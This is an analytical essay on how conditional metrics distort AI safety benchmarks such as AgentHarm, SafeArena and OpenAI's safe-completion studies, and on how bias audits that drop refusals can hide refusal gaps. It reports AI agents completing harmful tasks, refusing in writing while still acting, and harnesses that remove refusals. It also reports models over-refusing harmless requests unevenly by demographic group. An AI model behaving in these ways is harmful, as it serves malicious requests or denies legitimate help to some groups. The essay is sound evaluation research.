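*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 base tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In each, an agent is told to do something plainly malicious that takes several steps with simulated tools, such as finding a seller of fake passports and emailing an order. Every task has four variants, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. Each task also has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For the passport task, the agent has to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport.

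AgentHarm scores each task with a rubric written by hand. For the fake passport task, the rubric checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for the right document. An agent that meets only some of these conditions gets partial credit. An AI model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email fits the request. A separate AI judge reads all of the agent's messages and flags a refusal wherever it occurs, because some agents refuse only after several steps.

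Three numbers result. The harm score is the average rubric score over all runs, so it is a whole-set score. The refusal rate is the share of runs that the judge flags. The non-refusal harm score is the average over the remaining runs, a conditional score whose coverage is 1 minus the refusal rate. They are linked by

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × non-refusal harm score + refusal rate × average score of refused runs

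The last term would be zero if every agent refused before doing anything. Some agents complete part of the task before refusing, and the size of this partial harm can be calculated from the three published numbers. The table gives 2024 results for six of the 15 models, which received the harmful requests directly. The results come from the public test set of 264 tasks, but the researchers had to leave out about 16% of tasks for the Gemini models because of an interface error.

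| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score | Points of harm score from refused runs | Non-refusal harm score | Non-refusal score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 0.2 | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 0.0 | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 14.4% | 3.7 | 72.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.4 | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 0.0 | 62.7% | 67.7% |
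| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 83.0% | 77.7% |

For GPT-4o, runs without a refusal contributed 0.511 × 90.1 = 46.0 points of the harm score, and refused runs contributed the other 2.4. For Claude 3 Opus, refused runs contributed about a quarter of the total. Some of the points from refused runs may be for harmless first steps, such as a web search. Scoring every refused run as zero would have lowered Opus's harm score from 14.4% to 10.7%.

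Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fifth-lowest harm score of the 15 models but the highest non-refusal harm score. Mistral Large 2 had a harm score six times as high on the same tasks, but a lower non-refusal harm score. Ranking the models by refusal rate gives a third order. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had about half its harm score, probably because it was bad at the tasks, as it scored only 39.7% on the benign ones.

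### What the conditional score measures

Andriushchenko and colleagues report the conditional score to see whether a model keeps its ability when it does not refuse. Under adversarial prompts, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 16.7% of harmful tasks and scored 81.9% on the rest, nearly the same as its 82.0% on benign tasks. The model refused few tasks in either set, so refusals could have distorted the comparison only slightly.

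The results for direct requests also suggest that the non-refusal harm score mostly measures ability. It ranged from 29.3% to 91.0% across the 15 models, but each model's score was within about 10 points of its score on benign tasks. A less capable model would therefore score lower without being any more likely to refuse harmful requests.

This interpretation becomes less secure as refusals rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9 points higher on harmful tasks than on benign ones, and it is hard to see why a harmful request would improve its work. More likely, the 39 or so harmful runs it did not refuse involved easier tasks or more generous rubrics than the full benign set. A fairer test would compare those runs with the benign versions of the same tasks. Without that comparison, worst-case bounds like those used in clinical trials would put Claude's score between 13.5% and 98.7% if it had attempted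 all 264 tasks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also kept 132 tasks private so they would stay out of training data, and ran seven of the models on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score fell slightly, from 13.5% on the public tasks to 12.0% on the private ones, but its non-refusal harm score fell from 91.0% to 37.4%, which took it from first to sixth among the seven models. Claude 3 Opus's non-refusal harm score fell from 72.2% to 30.8%. GPT-4o, which attempted about half the tasks in both sets, fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The order of the seven models by harm score was the same on both sets, except that two nearly tied pairs swapped places.

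Small samples probably explain part of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two conditional scores are based on about 39 and 35 runs, and because each base task has four variants, those runs could come from as few as ten and nine different tasks. A change in the mix of runs may also contribute. Claude refused 73.5% of the private tasks, compared with 85.2% of the public ones, so the private average probably includes more runs in which it neither refused nor got very far.

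### Refusing, failing and succeeding

An agent that does not refuse a harmful task may still fail at it, so the refusal rate can't replace the harm score. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on newer models to test whether personal details about the user change an agent's behaviour. Without those details, GPT-5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7%, but their harm scores were 10.1% and 38.9%.

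GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% on the benign tasks, so inability alone is unlikely to explain its low harm score. Another possible reason is that the model accepted some tasks but didn't do what the user asked. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this in GPT-4o, which sometimes wrote a post discouraging self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. The harm in such a run is low, but a judge may not classify it as a refusal.

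The identity can also help explain a change within one model in Yildirim's results. When the user's message began with a short biography that mentioned a mental health condition, DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate rose to 61.9% and its harm score fell to 29.2%. If refused runs did no harm, the average harm score among the other runs was 74% without the biography and 77% with it. The drop in harm therefore seems to come from the extra refusals, with no sign that DeepSeek did less harm when it didn't refuse. The same calculation is less informative for Claude Opus 4.5, because the model refused all but about 10 of the 176 tasks. Its overall harm score of 5.5% is compatible with a score as high as 97% on the tasks it didn't refuse.

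The benchmark in *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) pairs 250 harmful tasks with 250 similar safe ones on four realistic websites, including a forum and an online shop. Human annotators separated the outcomes by sorting two agents' runs on 150 of the harmful tasks into four levels.

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused immediately | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Refused after starting | 45.1% | 0.7% |
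| Tried and failed | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Succeeded | 6.2% | 22.2% |

Qwen refused almost nothing but failed at more than three-quarters of the tasks, so counting every run without a refusal as a harmful success would overstate its success rate more than fourfold. Scoring only runs without a refusal makes Claude and Qwen look similarly dangerous, with success rates of 17% and 22%, although Qwen completed more than three times as many harmful tasks. About 70% of Claude's refusals came after it had started the task, and an evaluator who checked only its first reply would have missed them.

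Success can also be hard to measure. Tur and colleagues report two completion rates for GPT-4o on harmful tasks, 34.7% and 22.8%, apparently because an AI judge produced the first and automatic checks of the websites produced the second.

Tur and colleagues also wanted a safety score that an agent could not earn just by being incompetent. Their normalised safety score is the share of an agent's completed safe tasks for which it did not complete the harmful twin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0%, Llama-3.2-90B 34.0% and GPT-4o 31.7%. The score is useful for a single agent because it covers only tasks that the agent has shown it can do. But it is another conditional score. The tasks that count depend on what each agent can complete, so Llama's small lead over GPT-4o is based on two different sets of tasks.

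In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson reported a case in which refusals nearly disappeared but harmful success did not rise. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five agent harnesses, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and manages its steps. Each system received every request three times, for 150 responses per system. The table shows the results of direct requests for two of the models and one harness, DrugAgent. The last column assumes that every success was among the responses without a refusal.

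| System | Refused | Succeeded | Successes among responses without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% | 4 of 81 |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% | 2 of 137 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% | 75 of 122 |

With GPT-6-Luna, the harness removed most refusals, but harmful answers stayed rare, at 4 of 150 responses without it and 2 of 150 with it. With GPT-5.2, the same harness raised harmful answers from 2 of 150 (1.3%) to 75 of 150 (50.0%). A fall in refusals is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the harness adds. The rate of harmful answers among requests the model did not refuse is even more misleading for GPT-5.2, because it falls from 100% to 61%, as if the harness had made the model safer.

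These conditional rates are approximate because Lee and colleagues detected refusals by keywords and successes with AI judges, so a few responses could count as both. They also warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve, which is a good reason to report failures separately from refusals. A developer whose agent causes little harm because it refuses is in a better position than one whose agent keeps trying but gets the chemistry wrong.

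Evaluators can also combine willingness and ability in one score. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of its ratings for being specific and convincing.

### Conditional harm rates in 2026

Researchers still report harm among requests that a model did not refuse, and this measure still moves in the opposite direction to total harm. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) developed MOSAIC, a method that lets an agent reason about safety before each step and gives it a tool for refusing. They added these features to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training, and trained four smaller models to use them. The table gives three of their AgentHarm results before and after applying MOSAIC.

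| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score | Non-refusal harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% → 92% | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.31 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0% → 91% | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.57 |
| Phi-4 (trained) | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 0.63 |

Agarwal and colleagues list the higher non-refusal scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 as a drawback of the method, but their own explanation undercuts this. They suggest that the few tasks the models do not refuse are probably ones they do not recognise as harmful and so complete. If so, the average rose because refusals removed the easily recognised tasks from it.

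The published averages don't show how the original GPT-4o scored on the always-answered tasks. The original refused nothing by this count, so those tasks are the 8% that GPT-4o still attempted with MOSAIC. Its original score on them could have been anything from 0 to 1 and still fit an overall average of 0.31. But Agarwal and colleagues ran both versions on the same benchmark, so they could look up the original scores on those tasks without new runs.

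The baseline is also in doubt. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-4o originally refused none of the tasks, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it refused 48.9%. The difference may arise because Agarwal and colleagues counted only uses of the refusal tool, which the original GPT-4o did not have. Written refusals would then have stayed in the original model's average, mostly as zeros, and lowered it. If GPT-4o did refuse about half the tasks in writing, its original score on the rest would be about 0.6, close to the later 0.67.

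Phi-4 shows the reverse pattern. After training, it refused less and did more harm overall, and its non-refusal harm score was the only measure on harmful tasks that improved. However, the changes are small enough to be noise. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training six times on another model, the harm score varied from 0.03 to 0.15.

Other harm rates are conditional on what an agent does rather than on whether it refuses. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven models a tool for reading web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. They recorded whether the model called the tool and whether its answer was harmful. Their headline result is that 74.5% of answers given after a tool call were harmful, averaged over the seven models.

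One of the seven figures in that average is 100%, for Mistral-7B, which called the tool on only 23 requests. Those 23 cases count as much as the 266 calls by Mistral-Nemo-12B. The headline does not depend heavily on them, since it would be 70.3% without Mistral-7B. The ranking of models is more sensitive. Mistral-7B is the most harmful of the seven after a call, but third when all requests count, with a harm rate of 67.2%. Nawal and colleagues split that total into two parts:

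harm rate = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)

For Mistral-7B this is 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 = 0.67. Nearly nine-tenths of its harm came from answers it gave without opening the page. The formula is like the one for AgentHarm, where the excluded runs contribute little because they are refusals. Here they contribute most of the total, so scoring them as zero would greatly understate the harm. Nawal and colleagues point out that a model could improve its score after calls by no longer using the tool and answering harmfully from memory.

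They also found that 33.6% of the calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. These calls did no damage in themselves because the tool could only read pages. But an agent that can send messages or make payments might refuse in writing and still carry out the request. An evaluator who dropped every run containing a refusal would then miss that harm. AgentHarm's main score avoids this because the rubric applies to every run, whatever the refusal judge decides.

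## OpenAI's safe-completion study: helpfulness of safe answers and severity of unsafe ones

Safety training can change how a model answers a risky request as well as whether it answers. OpenAI designed safe-completion training to do this and used it in GPT-5, released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that the method makes safe answers more helpful and unsafe answers less severe. Both findings rest partly on conditional scores, which measure helpfulness only among a model's safe answers and severity only among its unsafe ones.

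### Rewarding the answer instead of judging the request

Refusal training teaches a model to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained this way, gave a full answer with currents and battery types when the request read like an engineering problem. It refused when the request began by asking how to light the material from a distance.

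Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples that follow OpenAI's written policy and take one of three forms: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative. An answer that fully complies with the policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline cases fall in between. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has h = 0.9 and s = 0, a curt refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6,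 so training favours the overview.

### Two pairs of models and two conditional measures

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair were versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair were o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may not explain every difference between them.

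Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. An AI grader classified the intent behind each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use. Dual-use prompts seemed legitimate, but their answers could be misused. AI graders also marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and rated harm as negligible, low, moderate or high.

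The share of answers that are safe is calculated over the whole set. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised this share on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three types, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The other two main measures are conditional. "Helpfulness given safe output" is the average helpfulness of the safe answers, and the severity measure is the distribution of harm ratings among the unsafe ones.

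### Helpfulness among safe answers

Yuan and colleagues left unsafe answers out of the helpfulness score to avoid mixing quality with safety. This is sensible because the helpfulness grader had instructions to ignore safety, so it would probably have given the top score of 4 to o3's detailed but unsafe answer about igniting fireworks.

But dropping unsafe answers also removes some of the most helpful ones, and it removes more of them from the less safe model. The table shows an invented case with 100 dual-use prompts.

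| Type of answer | Helpfulness | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, safe | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Flat refusal, safe | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Partial answer, safe | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Full answer, unsafe | 4 | 20 | 10 |

The only difference is that ten unsafe full answers have become safe partial answers, each one point less helpful. Average helpfulness over all 100 answers falls from 2.80 to 2.70. Helpfulness given safe output rises from 2.50 to 2.56, because ten answers with a score of 3 have joined a group that averaged 2.5. The training made the model safer in this example, but the conditional score makes the model look more helpful. If the new partial answers had scored 2 instead, the conditional score would have fallen.

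This kind of error could explain some or all of the controlled pair's result on dual-use prompts, where the gain in helpfulness was small and the safe-completion model was also safer. It is less likely to explain the result on malicious prompts, where helpfulness rose by more than one point and safety hardly changed.

A bound shows how much of a one-point gain could come from selection. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers are safe for each model. Then at least 80 prompts get a safe answer from both models, which makes them the counterpart of always-answered items, and each model has at most 10 safe answers to other prompts. Selection flatters the new model most if its 10 extra answers all score 4 and the old model's all score 1. Without those answers, the gain would be

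(90 × 1 − 10 × 3) / 80 = 0.75

At least three-quarters of a point would then be a real difference in how the two models answered the same prompts. With equal safety rates, selection could explain the whole gain only if at most 75% of each model's answers were safe. Yuan and colleagues also report a gain of about 0.5 points on prompts about biological risks, again with equal safety in the controlled pair. Selection could explain all of that gain only if at most about 86% of each model's answers were safe.

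On the rating scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a useful alternative scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without doing any more of what a malicious user asked. Safe-completion training rewards such refusals, so the gain on malicious prompts shows that the training worked as intended.

Multiplying the safety rate by the average helpfulness score of the safe answers gives the average helpfulness over all answers, with each unsafe answer counted as zero. This measure resembles the training reward. In the invented example, it rises from 0.8 × 2.50 = 2.0 to 0.9 × 2.56 = 2.3. For all three types of intent, GPT-5 had a higher safety rate than o3 and a higher helpfulness score among safe answers, so its product is also higher.

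### Severity among unsafe answers

Among unsafe answers, the safe-completion models had a smaller share with moderate or high harm than the refusal-trained models, for all three types of intent. This could happen without any reduction in severe harm, because a model that replaces flat refusals with partial answers may produce more mild violations, which lower the share of severe ones. Unlike a flat refusal, a partial answer can include slightly too much dangerous detail.

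Suppose a refusal-trained model gives 100 unsafe answers on a test, of which 40 are severe. After safe-completion training, it gives the same 100 unsafe answers plus 50 mildly unsafe ones. The severe share falls from 40% to 27% (40 of 150). The model appears to make milder mistakes, although it gives just as many severe answers and more unsafe ones overall. The table compares this with two other possible changes, assuming that the test produced 1,000 answers.

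| Change from the original model | Unsafe answers | Severe answers | Severe share of unsafe answers | Severe share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| 50 mild violations added | 150 | 40 | 27% | 4% |
| 50 mild violations removed | 50 | 40 | 80% | 4% |
| 20 severe violations removed | 80 | 20 | 25% | 2% |

Halving the number of severe answers gives nearly the same conditional score as adding 50 mild violations. Removing 50 mild violations makes the model safer but doubles its conditional score. The severe share of all answers avoids these errors. It equals the unsafe share of all answers multiplied by the severe share of unsafe answers.

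If the unsafe share stays the same or falls, a lower severe share among unsafe answers means fewer severe answers. If the unsafe share rises, the severe share has to fall enough to offset the increase. In the dilution example, unsafe answers increase by half, so there would be fewer severe answers only if the severe share fell by more than a third.

Dilution can't explain the production result, because GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers than o3 for every type of intent. For the same reason, it can't explain the controlled pair's result on dual-use prompts. It could still explain the pair's result on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures are probably less severe. That is plausible, but such failures would lower the average severity of unsafe answers even if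 the number of severe answers stayed the same.

### Converting the biorisk result into a rate per request

Of the severity differences for which Yuan and colleagues give numbers, the largest is on 620 prompts related to biological risks. To detect unnecessary refusals, the researchers included some harmless questions that looked dangerous. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

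Converting these percentages into rates per request requires the share of each model's answers that were unsafe, which Yuan and colleagues show only as bars in a chart. If 20% of o3's answers and 10% of GPT-5's were unsafe, for example, the rates per request would be

o3: 0.20 × 42.7% = 8.5%

GPT-5: 0.10 × 14.7% = 1.5%

The direction of the result does not depend on these invented shares. GPT-5 would have needed 2.9 times as many unsafe answers as o3 to produce as many moderately or highly harmful ones. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 was substantially safer than o3 on these prompts, so its rate of moderately or highly harmful answers per request must have been at least 65% lower. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 was the safer model on this test, but not that safe-completion training was the reason. In the controlled pair, which isolates the effect of that training, the two models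 were about equally safe on biorisk prompts, and the unsafe answers again shifted towards lower harm.

### Checks that keep every answer

Yuan and colleagues provide two checks that don't drop any answers. In an appendix, they plot the severity of unsafe answers as a share of all answers, safe and unsafe, and report that safe-completion training still moves answers from more severe to less severe categories. This addresses dilution, because additional mild violations can't reduce the severe share of all answers. However, the chart combines all topics for each type of intent, so it doesn't show what happened on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, shows severity only among unsafe answers.

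For the other check, Yuan and colleagues selected 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and showed human reviewers two answers to each, one from each model in a pair, without naming the models. Three to five people judged each comparison. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, and chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie.

| Human rating | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 |
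|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe or borderline safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The helpfulness result answers the main objection to the conditional score. Reviewers compared answers to the same prompt, including unsafe answers, so a refusal-trained model could win with a detailed but dangerous answer. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model still won 53% of comparisons, lost 30% and tied 17%. The win rate can't confirm the size of the gains on the 1–4 scale because it doesn't measure how much better an answer was. It also can't confirm the small gain on dual-use prompts because it combines them with benign and malicious ones.

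The safety ratings also support the claim that failures became milder. In the controlled pair, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe, the worst rating, was 33% lower with safe-completion training. The share rated clearly or borderline unsafe fell from 13% to 10%, a drop of about 23%, so the proportion of unsafe answers that were clearly unsafe fell by roughly 13%. For GPT-5 compared with o3, clearly unsafe answers fell by 50% and all unsafe answers by about a third, so that proportion fell by about a quarter. In both pairs, much of the reduction in clearly unsafe answers came from having fewer unsafe answers overall.

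Yuan and colleagues chose human reviewers with a strong record on knowledge work, who may not have had the technical background to recognise a dangerous detail in chemistry or cybersecurity. The reviewers' ratings are still valuable because they were independent of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had revised its rules on illicit behaviour to allow general information it would previously have refused to give, and a grader using OpenAI's policy could not show whether outsiders would consider the resulting answers safe.

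The evidence supports the claim that safe-completion training made the controlled model more helpful on prompts about illicit behaviour without making it less safe overall. It also supports the claim that the training reduced the most harmful answers, although the size of that reduction is less certain than the conditional percentages suggest. There is good evidence that GPT-5, compared with o3 as a product, is safer and more helpful and gives less severe unsafe answers. The evidence is weakest that helpfulness improved on dual-use prompts and that failures on malicious illicit prompts became milder.

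### What later system cards report

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Since OpenAI began safe-completion training, the cards' main safety measure has covered all test prompts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports "not_unsafe", the share of prompts on which the model did not produce prohibited content.

The GPT-5 card still uses severity among unsafe answers to explain one poor result. The non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a category of exploitative sexual content, and OpenAI says a manual review found that the prohibited outputs were of low severity. If that was true of all of them, the additional violations matter less than the score suggests. Readers could have checked this if OpenAI had reported the number of outputs at each severity level for both models.

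OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often violations would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automated grader to label the new replies. For example, OpenAI forecast 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. The severity percentages for biorisk don't give a rate per request like this one, but the forecast doesn't distinguish mild violations from severe ones.

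The forecast also shows that a whole-set score depends on which prompts are in the set. On OpenAI's test of difficult prompts, the share of answers without prohibited sexual content rose from 94.4% for GPT-5.5 to 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated ordinary use, however, the share of replies with such content also rose, from 0.05% to 0.07%. Chance may explain some of this disagreement, since OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons. But OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns there and in its August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that the error rates do not represent average use.

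OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its main measure the "safe completion rate". This rate measures whether the model's response and actions comply with policy, not whether the answer is helpful. The card therefore also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. This is a better design than scoring helpfulness only among safe answers, because the type of request determines which items count towards each measure. A model therefore can't raise its helpfulness score by giving unsafe answers that drop out of the average.

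The choice of prompts can still introduce selection bias. For one of Astra's tests, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 should be expected to score lower for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so they test whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks. The comparison with the older models is still unfair, because a prompt written to defeat one model may work less well against another that is no safer overall.

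## Bias audits that discard refusals

Auditors test a model for social bias by giving it prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then comparing scores for the responses. They often drop refusals before scoring, which removes evidence of one kind of bias. Most requests in these audits are harmless, so a model that refuses them more often for one group treats that group worse.

### What the filter removed

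Kashif and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions. In the attitude prompts, they asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to such a person. In the action prompts, they asked what should be done, for example about a request for housing assistance. Three small models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, produced 360 responses to each set, half about each nationality.

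The filter counted a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters. After checks by hand, 154 refusals remained, all from Llama, with 63 in the attitude set and 91 in the action set.

| Prompts | Llama refusals, North Korean | Llama refusals, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
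| Action | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

An audit that discarded these responses would still have found some bias in the other 566. When Llama judged the attitude answers, for instance, it flagged those about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as those about Americans. But the audit's results would not have shown that one model refused nearly every action prompt about North Koreans.

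### Scoring the refusals as well

The obvious fix is to stop filtering out refusals. Kashif and colleagues scored every refusal with seven instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind, so these three could not reveal a gap. For the other four, the table gives the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores (word lists) or flag rates (judges).

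| Instrument | Attitude, answers only | Attitude, with refusals | Action, answers only | Action, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none flagged | none flagged |

For three of the four, adding the refusals made North Koreans look better treated than before. The reason is arithmetic. When refusals score zero for bias, each group's average is scaled down by its coverage, so

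ratio with refusals = ratio among answers × ratio of coverages

In the action set, the three models together answered 122 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 147 of 180 about Americans, so the coverage ratio is 0.83. For Bias-Lexicon, multiplying 0.98 by this ratio gives the 0.81 in the table. A model that refused every prompt about North Koreans would get a perfect score for its treatment of them.

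HurtLex, a list of hateful and offensive words, is only an apparent exception, because the software splits "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. Every refusal therefore matched, and short refusals scored high because the score is divided by response length. Without "can" on the list, the ratios including refusals drop to 0.77 and 0.97.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those it gave the refusal itself as the harm. It applied the same reasoning to refusals of prompts about Americans. A judge that sees one response at a time cannot compare it with the model's response to the matching prompt about the other nationality, and the words "I can't assist with that request" are the same for either nationality. Kashif and colleagues conclude that a better judge would not solve the problem, because a refusal gap is a difference between two sets of responses.

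However, audits already find gaps in biased language by scoring each response separately and comparing group averages, and the same procedure works for refusals if the score distinguishes them from answers. A yes-or-no refusal label does this, whereas a bias score rates a polite refusal the same as a fair answer. Giving refusals a high bias score would deliberately repeat what HurtLex did by accident. The ratio would rise, but a reader couldn't tell whether the model had insulted a group or declined to help it.

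### How common uneven refusal is

These results show that a filter can hide a refusal gap, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Only one model, a small one, refused. North Korea is also an unusual case, since Llama may have refused because of sanctions on the country rather than bias against its people. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the topic led to the refusals. It reports that Google's Gemini often refused questions about North Korea, even on subjects the researchers classed as verified, where the other models refused none.

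Sanctions can't explain similar gaps elsewhere. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was sharper for some demographic groups, even on non-toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas tested the same version of Llama as Kashif and colleagues, and it refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The prompts that a related Llama model refused included a statement of pride in being Jewish.

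Refusal rates can also depend on the user's stated identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two models complete sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes after the user stated their race. Gemma 3 refused about 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. Qwen 3 never refused.

Work on images shows the same split between models. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision's rates ranged from 49.1% to 64.7%. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image generators to make faces look gay or straight and of a particular ethnicity. Gemini refused almost no requests.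 OpenAI's model refused 17% to 30%, depending on the source of the faces, and refused more often when the request contained the word "gay". It also sometimes refused a request and then carried out an identical one.

Uneven refusal therefore seems to be common among models that refuse often and to matter little for the many that hardly refuse at all. Which groups it disadvantages depends on the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used 800 templates to ask three models for demeaning content about 41 groups. They found gaps in refusal rates for every combination of model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish, and least often for targets such as Americans, men and Taoists. Here a refusal protects the group, so the model treats groups with low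 refusal rates worse. If an auditor pooled harmful and harmless prompts, two real gaps could cancel out.

### Reporting refusals beside bias

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both the refusal rate and the bias among completed answers for each group. They suggest a third category for responses that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. In the attitude set, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Counting these as refusals would have narrowed the gap, even though the people asking did get an answer.

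The second result is still a conditional score, and Llama answered 40 attitude prompts about Americans but only 17 about North Koreans. Because the prompts come in matched pairs, an auditor can avoid selection bias by comparing only the pairs in which the model answered both. The counts alone allow anywhere from 0 to 17 such pairs out of 60, but the stored responses would show the exact number. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) similarly leaves out 10 requests so that all ten of its models have answered the same set, and it reports refusal rates by gender in a separate table.

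Refusal rates also help readers judge results from audits that drop refusals. For *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 10,000 completions per group from each of several OpenAI models, using openings such as "Why are women so". GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the prompts about women and 0.59% of those about men. Wyer and colleagues call the remaining answers about women self-selected and treat their harm figures as lower bounds.

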